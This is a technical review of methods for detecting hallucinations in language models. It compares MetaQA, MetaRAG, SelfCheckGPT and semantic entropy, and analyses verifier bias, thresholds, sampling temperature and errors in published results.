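A verifier that always answers Yes is useless, and some models come close to doing so. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%).

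Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion after testing five models on questions about legal texts. When a choice such as "valid or void?" became a yes/no question in English, answers equivalent to No rose by 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that the models lean towards No regardless of what No means in the question. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

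However, this result depends on the comparison with the two-option question. Braun also asked the models whether they agreed that a clause was valid, and separately whether they disagreed. A consistent model would say Yes to exactly one of these, so half of its answers would be Yes. Braun's English counts for the two questions combined give 60% to 65% Yes for four of the models and 49% for GPT-4o. This comparison is more relevant to a test that sets a statement against its negation, and it suggests a lean towards Yes.

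The lean can reverse within one model, depending on how its probabilities are obtained. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open-weight model, 480 pairs of questions, one asking whether a label applied to a text and the other whether it did not. When the model wrote out its probabilities, it favoured Yes on both questions in 47 pairs and No on both in 10. When the researchers instead read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's next word, it favoured Yes on both in 4 pairs and No on both in 196. MetaQA's short verdicts are probably closer to the second method.

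When both rewrites in a matched pair get the same verdict, Yes or No, MetaQA always gives the pair one point out of two. This pulls the score towards 0.5 and gives no information about the answer. Qwen gave the same verdict to both rewrites in 42% of pairs by the next-word measure. However, Li and colleagues ran Qwen without its reasoning mode, and they cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

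The direction of the lean matters less than its size. Suppose a verifier ignores the rewrite in a fraction *b* of queries and says Yes, but otherwise judges as before. An expected score of *S* then becomes

$$S' = \frac{b}{2} + (1-b)S$$

A verifier that returns No in those queries has the same expected score. With *b* = 0.5, a true answer's expected score rises from 0.05 to 0.275 and a false answer's falls from 0.65 to 0.575. Both stay on the correct side of 0.5, but they are much closer together, so a score from ten verdicts can easily fall on the wrong side.

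The rates from Jain and colleagues give an idea of how often this could happen. Assume a verifier accepts 96% of true statements and 75% of false ones. For a true answer, *s* is 0.96 and *a* is 0.75, so the expected score is 0.395. For a false answer, the two rates swap and the expected score is 0.605. With five rewrites of each kind and independent verdicts, the flags would be as follows.

| Threshold | True answers flagged | False answers flagged |
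|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 69% |

A small change in the threshold makes a large difference because many answers score exactly 0.5. The real figures would be worse if errors in the verdicts tend to be correlated, as they may be when the rewrites are nearly identical. Judging code feedback also differs from checking facts, and a model may be especially likely to accept its own false statements. Still, the calculation shows that a heavily biased verifier can be somewhat useful if the tester chooses the threshold on examples with known answers.

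Those examples would also reveal the bias if the tester records the average penalties for synonym and antonym rewrites separately. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards Yes and others towards No. It reports the lower of a model's accuracies on the two kinds of question, because their mean can look respectable even when one is close to zero. A hallucination score of 0.5 is ambiguous in the same way. If the synonym average is near 0 and the antonym average near 1 across many answers, the verifier answers Yes to almost everything, whereas two averages near 0.5 suggest that it is guessing.

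## Does it find more hallucinations than asking the same question again?

MetaQA uses about 13 queries to check one answer. A tester could instead use those queries to repeat the original question and check whether the answers have the same meaning, which is a metamorphic test with identical inputs. When Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with a detector of this kind, MetaQA caught more hallucinations from each of the four models they tested. It still missed about half of those from GPT-4o, the strongest model.

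### How repeated questions expose guesses

The detector used for comparison comes from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023). It is based on the idea that a model will state a fact it has learned nearly every time, while details it invents will vary. If a model gives an obscure painter's birth year as 1861, then 1874, then 1858, it is probably guessing.

SelfCheckGPT takes a main answer at a sampling temperature of 0, the least random setting, and then 20 more answers at a temperature of 1.0. It compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the 20 samples. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of doing this, and the best was to ask a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. The score of sentence *i* over *N* samples is

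$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

where *x* is 0 if sample *n* supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the model's reply is neither Yes nor No.

To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% contained false information. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 out of 100, compared with 73.0 for a random ranking and 87.5 for the best measure based on GPT-3's own word probabilities.

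A harder task was to find entirely false sentences after excluding articles that GPT-3 had made up from start to finish. SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2, while random ranking scored 29.7. When the researchers compared the sentences with the opening of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples, the score rose to 65.3. Part of that gap may come from falsehoods that GPT-3 repeated across samples.

Asking the same question again misses hallucinations that the model repeats. If a model names Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Middlemarch* in the main answer and in all 20 samples, the score is 0, the same as for a true answer. Yang and colleagues found that a model mostly repeated the myth that people use only 10% of their brains when asked again, so SelfCheckGPT scored it only 0.2, while MetaQA scored it 0.75.

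Rewriting can help because it changes the task. An open question prompts the model to produce an answer, and the most likely answer may be a myth. The verifier judges a complete statement instead, and the same model may then reject a myth it would otherwise repeat.

In another of their examples, about a legal question, SelfCheckGPT scored the false answer 0.1 and MetaQA scored it 1.0. Yang and colleagues attribute the 1.0 to the verifier accepting none of the rewrites. But under their penalties, an answer scores only 0.5 when the verifier rejects every rewrite.

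### The test on 1,582 questions

Yang and colleagues drew their questions from three collections:

- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tempt models into common misconceptions. They used all of them.
- HotpotQA has questions that require combining or comparing several facts. They took 610 at random.
- FreshQA has questions that need current knowledge or rest on a false premise. They took 155 from before 2023, so that gaps in the models' training data would matter less.

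The researchers first had to correct TruthfulQA's answer key, which left out some correct answers. One question asks for cities that get more rain than Seattle, and the key listed Miami and New Orleans, among others, but not Dallas or Chicago. A strict comparison with the key would have counted the correct answer "Dallas" as a hallucination. The researchers updated 238 entries after checking them against sources such as government agencies.

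To label the answers, a language model compared each one with the reference answers and flagged those that needed human review. Two of the researchers then judged the flagged answers separately, disagreed on 0.5% of them, and settled those by discussion. The 0.5% doesn't account for any mistakes the language model made on answers it didn't flag.

GPT-4o hallucinated on 17% to 28% of the questions, depending on the collection. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B hallucinated on 50% to 55% of the HotpotQA questions. The table shows each detector's results at a threshold of 0.5, averaged over the three collections.

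| Model | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MetaQA | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.584 |
| | SelfCheckGPT | 0.625 | 0.306 | 0.403 |
| GPT-3.5 | MetaQA | 0.615 | 0.686 | 0.644 |
| | SelfCheckGPT | 0.654 | 0.377 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 8B | MetaQA | 0.717 | 0.432 | 0.589 |
| | SelfCheckGPT | 0.584 | 0.376 | 0.449 |
| Mistral 7B | MetaQA | 0.615 | 0.328 | 0.427 |
| | SelfCheckGPT | 0.521 | 0.147 | 0.229 |

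MetaQA had the higher average recall and F1 for every model. Its precision was also higher, except on GPT-3.5.

The following counts for GPT-4o are estimates based on its hallucination rates. The model gave about 340 false answers. MetaQA caught roughly 180 of them and SelfCheckGPT roughly 120, and each raised about 60 false alarms. MetaQA therefore caught about 50% more false answers than SelfCheckGPT with almost no increase in false alarms, but it still missed about 165.

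MetaQA's advantage over SelfCheckGPT was largest on TruthfulQA, the collection built around misconceptions. Averaged over the four models, MetaQA's recall there was 46%, compared with 19% for SelfCheckGPT. On HotpotQA, MetaQA's recall was 49% and SelfCheckGPT's was 41%. This fits the idea that rewriting helps most when a model keeps repeating a popular falsehood, although the three collections also differ in other ways.

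F1 makes some of these results look better than they are. GPT-3.5 hallucinated on 55% of the HotpotQA questions, so a detector that flagged every answer would have had an F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.717 for MetaQA and 0.695 for SelfCheckGPT. For Mistral, flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 0.68, well above MetaQA's 0.500. MetaQA's flags were still informative, since 73.5% of the Mistral answers it flagged were false, compared with 51% of all Mistral answers. On GPT-4o, which hallucinated less often, MetaQA's F1 was 0.658, far above the 0.44 from flagging every answer.

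#### Mistakes in the published figures

Yang and colleagues report in their abstract that MetaQA beat SelfCheckGPT by 0.041 to 0.113 in precision, 0.143 to 0.430 in recall and 0.154 to 0.368 in F1. But the averages in their results table give margins of −0.039 to 0.133 in precision, 0.056 to 0.309 in recall and 0.140 to 0.198 in F1. The F1 scores for Mistral also differ. The abstract lists 0.435 for MetaQA and 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT, while the table lists 0.427 and 0.229.

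The table's MetaQA scores for Llama 3 on HotpotQA are inconsistent. The table lists a precision of 0.712, a recall of 0.259 and an F1 of 0.567, but that precision and recall give an F1 of 0.380. If the recall is correct, MetaQA did worse than SelfCheckGPT on HotpotQA (which had an F1 of 0.478), and MetaQA's average F1 for Llama 3 falls from 0.589 to 0.526. If the F1 is correct, the recall should be about 0.47.

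The significance test also has a flaw. Yang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which estimates how likely such lopsided results would be if neither method were better. They report *p*-values of 0.0092 for precision, 0.00015 for recall and 0.0000305 for F1. These values match a test on 16 pairs of results, but four models and three collections make only 12, so they seem to have counted the four averages as additional results. With the 12 pairs alone, the *p*-values are about 0.02, 0.0015 and 0.0005, and the results still favour MetaQA.

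### Question categories, thresholds and cost

Yang and colleagues also compared the detectors on the six largest categories of TruthfulQA, which include misconceptions, law and health, and MetaQA did better in all six. They single out law and "confusion" as its strongest categories and suggest that such questions call for purely factual answers. In the confusion category, MetaQA detected up to 43% of the hallucinations with a precision of 70%. That recall is oddly low for a strong category, since MetaQA's average recall on TruthfulQA as a whole was 46%.

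The result does not depend on the exact threshold. MetaQA had higher recall than SelfCheckGPT at every threshold, and its F1 was 16% to 80% higher between 0.2 and 0.7. Three repeat runs on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 gave similar results up to 0.7. Above that, precision became unstable, which Yang and colleagues attribute to faulty rewrites that lower the scores of real hallucinations.

MetaQA also used fewer tokens per question.

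| Model | Answer alone | MetaQA | SelfCheckGPT | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 101 | 1,604 | 1,813 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 104 | 1,586 | 1,888 | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 | 1,821 | 2,491 | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 112 | 1,750 | 2,499 | 30% |

A tester could run SelfCheckGPT with less computation, however. Manakul and colleagues found that 4 samples worked nearly as well as 20, with a correlation with human ratings of whole articles of 76.5 instead of 78.3. Using a small entailment classifier instead of a language model to compare the sentences lowered the main detection score only from 93.4 to 92.5. Extra rewrites also bring diminishing returns in MetaQA, so the computation each method needs depends on how much accuracy the tester will give up. Both methods still need a lot of it. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026), which proposes another detector, describes the sampling methods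 as effective but notes that running the model several times takes substantial computation.

### Was the comparison fair?

SelfCheckGPT relies on varied samples, but Yang and colleagues may not have given it any. They report setting all models to a temperature of 0.1 in all experiments. At that setting, a model gives its most likely answer almost every time, even if it would often give a different one at 1.0. So the near-identical samples they describe as a weakness of SelfCheckGPT may be partly due to their own settings.

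The MetaQA paper reports that SelfCheckGPT, the baseline, did best at a *temperature* of 0.5 in early trials, but concludes from this that the *threshold* should be 0.5, which is a different setting. It is unclear which temperature the final comparison used. A later paper, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), kept to the original design in its version of SelfCheckGPT, with a temperature of zero for the main answer and a high temperature for the samples. MetaQA works better at low temperatures, so using the same temperature for both methods favours MetaQA.

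The shared threshold of 0.5 raises a similar problem, because the same uncertainty can produce different scores under the two methods. Suppose a model is unsure of a date and gives its most common answer in 60% of samples. SelfCheckGPT's expected score for that answer is 0.4, and with 20 samples the score reaches 0.5 only about a quarter of the time. If the same uncertainty makes MetaQA's verifier guess with even odds on each of ten rewrites, its expected score is 0.5, and it reaches the threshold 62% of the time. MetaQA would then flag far more of these answers even if both scores were equally informative.

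A fairer test would choose the best threshold for each detector on one set of questions and compare the detectors on another. Varying the threshold isn't enough if both detectors always use the same one. Still, a lower threshold for SelfCheckGPT would raise both its recall and its false alarms, and its precision was already below MetaQA's for three of the four models.

Yang and colleagues also didn't test a baseline that takes less compute, which is to ask the model ten times whether its original answer is true. MetaQA does two things that SelfCheckGPT does not: it rewrites the answer, and it asks the model to judge whether a statement is true. MetaQA was compared only with SelfCheckGPT, so the results don't show which of these two steps produced the gain. If asking about the original answer worked as well, the rewrites would be unnecessary.

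### Measuring disagreement by meaning

A stronger version of asking the same question again already existed when Yang and colleagues presented MetaQA in June 2025. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers at a temperature of 1 and group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. They use a language model, GPT-3.5 in most of their tests, to check for entailment.

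The detector then calculates the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If *P*(*C<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability of group *i*,

$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i)$$

If a model does not release its probabilities, the share of the ten answers in each group can be used as an estimate of *P*(*C<sub>i</sub>*). The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.90 if they split into groups of six, three and one, and 2.30 if all ten differ.

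Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the question, so unlike SelfCheckGPT's score, it does not depend on which answer the user received. In the six-three-one split, SelfCheckGPT would give a high score to the answer that came up only once and a lower score to the most common answer, while the semantic entropy is 0.90 for both.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, search queries and simple maths problems. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated on exact wording, which treats every paraphrase as a different answer.

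Grouping answers by meaning can also produce errors. In one case, a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in the rest. The detector put the two dates in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

Another baseline in that study, closer to MetaQA, shows the model its sampled answers and measures the probability the model gives to the main one being true. It averaged 0.698 but seemed to improve as models got larger. If that trend holds, MetaQA's reliance on the model's own verdicts could be less of a handicap with newer models than the results for Mistral 7B suggest.

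Like SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy can miss false answers that a model repeats consistently. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect confabulations, their term for false answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them. They also suggest that rephrasing the input could extend their method into a form of cross-examination, which would bring it closer to metamorphic testing.

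### Asking by a different route

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) present DrHall in *Detecting and Reducing the Factual Hallucinations of Large Language Models*. Unlike MetaQA, DrHall rephrases the input to make the model answer again by a different route. They assume that a hallucinated answer is more likely than a true one to change when the route changes.

Zheng and colleagues count six basic relations and three composite ones in DrHall. The techniques include asking the model to reason step by step, asking in several languages and supplying outside information. For example, a tester might ask in English who wrote *Middlemarch*, then ask in French, then ask with a request to list George Eliot's novels first. If two answers are Eliot and one is Brontë, the disagreement is a sign of a possible hallucination, and the majority vote offers a correction. MetaQA can only flag an answer, because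 rejecting "Brontë wrote *Middlemarch*" does not identify the real author.

Wu and colleagues tested DrHall on three datasets of ordinary language and code, and report that it outperformed existing methods, often by a large margin. Voting fails if most routes lead to the same false answer. Zheng and colleagues see this as a limitation of both DrHall and MetaQA, which miss a falsehood that the model repeats under every variation. The relation that brings in outside information could avoid this problem, but it loses the advantage of needing only the model.

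### What newer studies compare

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used MetaQA as a baseline or repeated its evaluation on newer models. Studies of new detectors usually compare them with older sampling methods. For instance, *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) uses SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy as baselines on HotpotQA, a dataset also used in the MetaQA study.

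Those baselines can be weak. On its own benchmark, *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for the best approximation of SelfCheckGPT, both only slightly better than chance. Farquhar and colleagues measured 0.790 for semantic entropy. A detector that combined 31 signals, including semantic entropy and the stability of answers under paraphrase, reached 0.825 in its best run. Beating SelfCheckGPT is therefore a modest achievement on some benchmarks, and MetaQA's lead over it doesn't show how MetaQA would rank among current detectors.

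## How does the method work when there is a document to check against?

With a RAG system, a detector can compare the answer with the retrieved documents instead of relying on the verifier's memory. Sok and colleagues, at the car-parts maker Forvia, designed MetaRAG to do this. It splits the answer into factoids, or single statements of fact. It then rewrites each factoid and checks every rewrite against the retrieved text. The whole answer gets the highest score of any of its factoids.

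### Scoring each factoid

The splitting prompt requires complete sentences with one fact each. For instance, "Marie Curie discovered polonium and radium" becomes two factoids. The prompt also requires the model to keep wrong or nonsensical statements without correcting them, because correcting an error would hide it from the detector.

Two more prompts produce *N* synonym rewrites and *N* antonym rewrites of each factoid. As in MetaQA, the antonym prompt asks for negations. The verifier then gets one rewrite at a time with the retrieved text, which it must treat as true. It replies Yes if the text clearly and completely supports the rewrite, No if the text contradicts it, and Not sure if the text isn't enough to decide.

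The penalties are the same as in MetaQA. Each factoid's score *S<sub>i</sub>* is the average penalty over its 2*N* rewrites, and the score of an answer with *M* factoids is the highest of these:

$$H = \max_{1 \le i \le M} S_i$$

In an invented example, a company's travel policy allows premium economy on flights over six hours and sets a meal allowance of €60 a day. A chatbot tells an employee that premium economy is allowed on flights over six hours, that the meal allowance is €80 a day, and that the company pays for lounge access. An accurate verifier would give these verdicts.

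| Factoid | Retrieved text | Synonym rewrites | Antonym rewrites | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium economy is allowed on flights over six hours. | Supports it | Yes | No | 0 |
| The meal allowance is €80 a day. | Contradicts it | No | Yes | 1 |
| The company pays for lounge access. | Doesn't mention it | Not sure | Not sure | 0.5 |

The answer scores 1, and the factoid scores show the employee which claim to distrust most.

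Unlike in MetaQA, a false claim can score 1 even when the model is highly confident in it, provided the text contradicts the claim and the verifier interprets the text correctly.

### How splitting can go wrong

Language models usually split answers into claims accurately. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misrepresented the answer, and another 13 made no sense on their own, for instance because they contained an unexplained pronoun.

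*Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out, however, that a bad split can make the overall verdict wrong even if the verifier judges every part correctly. For example, an answer might correctly say that the company pays for lounge access on flights over ten hours. If the splitter drops the condition and writes "The company pays for lounge access", MetaRAG may raise a false alarm. Splitting can also hide an error. "The trip was cancelled because the budget ran out" might become "The trip was cancelled" and "The budget ran out". If both are true but unrelated, the false claim about the cause is never checked.

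*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part had its own matching evidence and the verdicts were reliable. Splitting could make no difference or do harm when the evidence was coarser and the verdicts were noisy. MetaRAG is closer to the second case because it checks every factoid against the same text, which the system fetched for the whole question.

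### Why take the highest score?

An average would hide a single false claim in a long answer. If nine factoids score 0 and one scores 1, the average is 0.1, far below the threshold of 0.5, but the maximum is 1.

The price is more false alarms. Suppose each true factoid has a probability *q* of reaching the threshold by mistake, and these mistakes are independent. An entirely correct answer with *M* factoids then raises a false alarm with probability

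$$1 - (1 - q)^M$$

| Factoids in a correct answer | False alarms if *q* = 2% | False alarms if *q* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% |

Extra rewrites reduce *q*. Suppose the verifier wrongly reverses 5% of its verdicts, again independently. With two rewrites of each kind, a true factoid reaches 0.5 if at least two of the four verdicts are wrong, which happens 1.4% of the time. With five of each kind, at least five of the ten must be wrong, which happens less than 0.01% of the time. The real gain is probably much smaller, because a verifier that misreads the text for one rewrite is likely to misread it for the others.

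Current systems often give long answers. NashNova Research's *AgenticFinBench* (2026) audited the claims that 18 combinations of model and agent software made in answering 230 financial questions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 42 claims per answer with the WorkBuddy software and 127 with Pi. The audit failed to confirm 2.7% of the WorkBuddy claims and 2.0% of the Pi claims, but 44% of the WorkBuddy answers and 67% of the Pi answers contained at least one unconfirmed claim. Because Pi's answers contain three times as many claims, scoring each answer by its worst claim makes Pi look less reliable, even though a smaller share of its claims went unconfirmed.

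If the unconfirmed claims had been independent, about 92% of the Pi answers would have contained at least one. The actual share was lower, so the unconfirmed claims cluster in certain answers. Verifier errors may cluster too, so the table above probably overstates how fast false alarms accumulate.

### Claims the text doesn't settle

In the travel example, every verdict on lounge access is Not sure, so the factoid scores exactly 0.5 no matter how many rewrites the tester makes. Sok and colleagues' flagging rule has two versions, which treat this score differently. With the threshold at 0.5, MetaRAG flags every answer whose only fault is an unsupported claim if a score has to reach the threshold, but flags none of them if a score has to exceed it.

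In one example from Sok and colleagues, a chatbot claims that LGBTQ+ refugees automatically receive protection in a certain country, but the retrieved legal text contains no evidence for this. The claim scores 0.5, exactly the threshold they used throughout their experiments. They suggest a stricter threshold of 0.3 for sensitive topics, which would catch this claim.

The paper doesn't specify which rule the experiments followed. Its annotators counted an answer as hallucinated if the retrieved text failed to support any factoid in it, and only the "reach" rule fits those labels. Some configurations caught every hallucinated answer, which also suggests that rule, provided the test included claims absent from the text.

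Even under the "reach" rule, a threshold of 0.5 can miss an unsupported claim because of a single verdict. If the verifier replies Yes to one synonym rewrite of the claim, the score drops to 0.375 with two rewrites of each kind, or 0.45 with five, and the claim passes. A threshold of 0.3 would catch it and still pass a true factoid with one reversed verdict, which would score only 0.25 or 0.1. A tester who wants to catch unsupported claims therefore has good reason to set the threshold somewhat below 0.5.

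A document can also contradict a claim without mentioning it. If the travel policy lists every expense the company covers and lounge access isn't among them, a verifier could reasonably treat the claim that lounge access is covered as contradicted and score it 1.

How a method treats unsupported claims can greatly change its results. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems on questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. When GPT-5 answered the data protection questions with a retriever called E5, 36.2% of its answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, but only 5.3% contained a contradicted claim. The 5.3% figure may be unreliable, because in 5 of the paper's 16 results, the number of answers with a contradicted claim is higher than the number with an unsupported or contradicted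 claim, which is impossible under the paper's definitions.

Many unsupported claims are true. In *AgenticFinBench*, between 43% and 91% of the claims with no support in the material an agent had gathered were correct, depending on the system. GPT-6 Astra correctly explained that the cost of capital includes both lenders' interest and the return investors demand, although nothing it had retrieved contained that definition. MetaRAG would treat this definition like the claim about lounge access, even though hardly anyone needs a document to support the definition, while an employee does need a company document to support the claim about lounge access.

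### The test on 67 answers

Sok and colleagues tested MetaRAG on 67 chatbot answers, 31 of them hallucinated, based on 23 internal company documents such as policy manuals and analytical reports. They tried 26 configurations, varying the models, the number of rewrites and the sampling temperature. The models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and some of the verification used a mix of four models that included Claude Sonnet 4.

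The best single run used two rewrites of each kind and the mixed verifier, and had an F1 of 0.939. The full table and one list of results give it a precision of 0.885 and a recall of 1.000, which fits 31 hits and 4 false alarms (31/35 is about 0.89). Another list swaps the two figures, which must be a mistake because no whole number of hits out of 31 gives a recall of 0.885. The error remains in the version that Sok and colleagues published in the workshop proceedings in December 2025.

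Repeating this configuration with five random seeds gave an average F1 of 0.911. The same models with five rewrites of each kind averaged 0.940, although their original run had scored only 0.923. The best of 26 results on such a small test is partly due to luck. All these scores are still far above the 0.63 that a detector would get by flagging every answer.

Ten pairs of configurations differ only in the number of rewrites. The table shows their averages, calculated from the full results.

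| | Two rewrites of each kind | Five rewrites of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.887 |
| Recall | 0.948 | 0.896 |
| F1 | 0.870 | 0.890 |
| Time per answer | 2.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Tokens per answer | 30,400 | 79,000 |

Precision rose in nine of the ten pairs, as would be expected if extra verdicts average out the verifier's mistakes on true factoids. Recall fell in seven, possibly because an unsupported claim is more likely to get at least one favourable verdict from ten than from four, and so fall below the 0.5 threshold.

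Using five rewrites of each kind instead of two raises F1 by 0.02 but more than doubles the time and tokens used. With a single verifier, an answer with *M* factoids and *N* rewrites of each kind takes 1 + *M*(2*N* + 2) queries, so ten factoids need 61 queries with two rewrites of each kind and 121 with five. With five of each kind, MetaRAG uses more than 40 times as many tokens as MetaQA because it repeats the process for every factoid and includes the retrieved text in every verification query. It takes only seconds because the queries run in parallel.

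Using GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4.1 mini to split the answers increased token use by 17% to 29% in six matched pairs, which suggests that GPT-4.1 produced more factoids. Precision fell in four of the six pairs. With more factoids, the maximum is more likely to reflect a verifier error, but differences this small on 67 answers are weak evidence.

#### What the test leaves out

The answers were short, with a median of 83 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms in long ones. Sok and colleagues also edited some answers, adding or removing unsupported details to balance the two classes, but they don't report how many. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. A language model labelled the answers first, then human annotators reviewed them and made the final decision. If the first labels influenced the annotators, the final labels may favour detectors that also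 rely on a language model's judgement.

Testing on similar numbers of correct and hallucinated answers makes the precision look better than it would be in ordinary use. The best run wrongly flagged 4 of the 36 correct answers, or 11%. Suppose a company's chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them hallucinated. At the same rates, MetaRAG would catch all 100 but would also flag 100 correct answers, so half of its flags would be false alarms. The 11% figure is also uncertain because it rests on only four errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%.

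The documents are confidential, so other researchers can't repeat the test. The labels apply only to whole answers, so the results don't show whether MetaRAG flagged the right factoid. Sok and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also compared MetaRAG only with other versions of itself, not with the obvious alternative of showing the verifier the original factoid and the text.

### Are the rewrites needed?

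There is less reason to rewrite factoids when there is a document to check them against than there was in MetaQA. If the verifier and the rewrites are both accurate, the verdict on the original factoid determines the verdicts on all its rewrites. Factoids the document supports score 0, those it contradicts score 1, and those it does neither for score 0.5, so checking the original once would give the same information as checking ten rewrites. Rewrites can help only when the verifier makes mistakes, by averaging them out or by offsetting a tendency to say Yes. They can also add mistakes if they change the meaning.

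Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the nearest later comparison in *RT4CHART*. Their detector splits an answer into claims and checks each one directly, first against overlapping sections of the retrieved text and then against all of it. It flags the answer if any claim is unsupported or contradicted, much as MetaRAG does. They compared it with a version of MetaQA that rewrites the answer and checks the rewrites against the text, using two test sets, RAGTruth++ (408 answers) and RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 answers).

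| Test set | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ | Direct check of each claim | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| | Direct check of the whole answer | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| | Adapted MetaQA | 0.941 | 0.216 | 0.352 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | Direct check of each claim | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |
| | Adapted MetaQA | 0.853 | 0.102 | 0.182 |

The adapted MetaQA rarely raised false alarms but missed 78% of the hallucinated answers in the first set and 90% in the second. A single prompt that asked GPT-4o mini to check the whole answer did far better than the rewrites. Yu and colleagues report an 83% improvement in F1 over the strongest baseline, but they measure it against a commercial detector that scored 0.424. The improvement over the single prompt is about 7%.

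This counts against rewriting whole answers, but it doesn't test MetaRAG, because the adapted MetaQA doesn't split answers into factoids. When a long answer contains one false detail, most of the statements in its rewrite are still supported, so a verifier can easily miss the detail. Splitting the answer might remove much of this problem. The answer key for the larger set may also favour direct checking, because a language model selected the labels that needed review and two of the authors then decided those cases.

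Direct checking also makes many mistakes. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini, one of MetaRAG's verifiers, to check claims against European heart guidelines. They reviewed all 606 cases in which it judged a claim refuted and found that 284 were real hallucinations and 235 were verifier errors. Most of the rest involved a different source or an older version of a guideline. A single run found 36% to 41% of the known hallucinations, while three runs combined found 71% to 80%.

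One direct verdict per claim is therefore not always enough, and MetaRAG's extra verdicts could be useful. But as with MetaQA, a tester could instead ask about the original claim several times, or ask several models, without risking a faulty rewrite. A fair test would give both approaches the same claims, retrieved text and number of verdicts. No study appears to have done this for MetaRAG.

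## What does sampling temperature change?

At each step, a language model gives a score to every word (or word fragment) that could come next. Sampling temperature controls how strongly those scores determine the choice. At a low temperature, the model almost always picks the highest-scoring word. Raising the temperature makes it pick other words more often.

When Yang and colleagues tested MetaQA on GPT-3.5, it worked better at low temperatures. In MetaRAG, changing only the temperature of the rewriting step made little difference. Several of the newest commercial models no longer let users change the temperature, so testers may have to control randomness in other ways.

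### From scores to probabilities

A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of word *i* and *T* is the temperature,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In an invented example, a model has to complete the sentence "*Middlemarch* was written by", and only three names are possible.

| Next word | Score | *T* = 0.1 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1 |
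|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliot | 2 | 99.995% | 77.1% | 66.5% |
| Brontë | 1 | 0.005% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Austen | 0 | almost 0% | 4.4% | 9.0% |

At a temperature of 0.7, for instance, the three exponentials are *e*<sup>2/0.7</sup> = 17.41, *e*<sup>1/0.7</sup> = 4.17 and *e*<sup>0</sup> = 1. They add up to 22.58, and 17.41/22.58 is 0.771.

Temperature never changes how the model ranks the possible next words. If Brontë had the highest score, a temperature of 0.1 would make the model output her name almost every time. A low temperature therefore makes the output more consistent but doesn't correct the model when its highest-scoring answer is wrong.

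When two words have nearly equal scores, the choice between them stays random even at low temperatures. If Eliot scored 2 and Brontë 1.95, the model would still name Brontë 38% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of 0, because it would divide by zero. By convention, 0 means the model always takes the highest-scoring word, which is called greedy decoding.

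### The first answer and the rewrites

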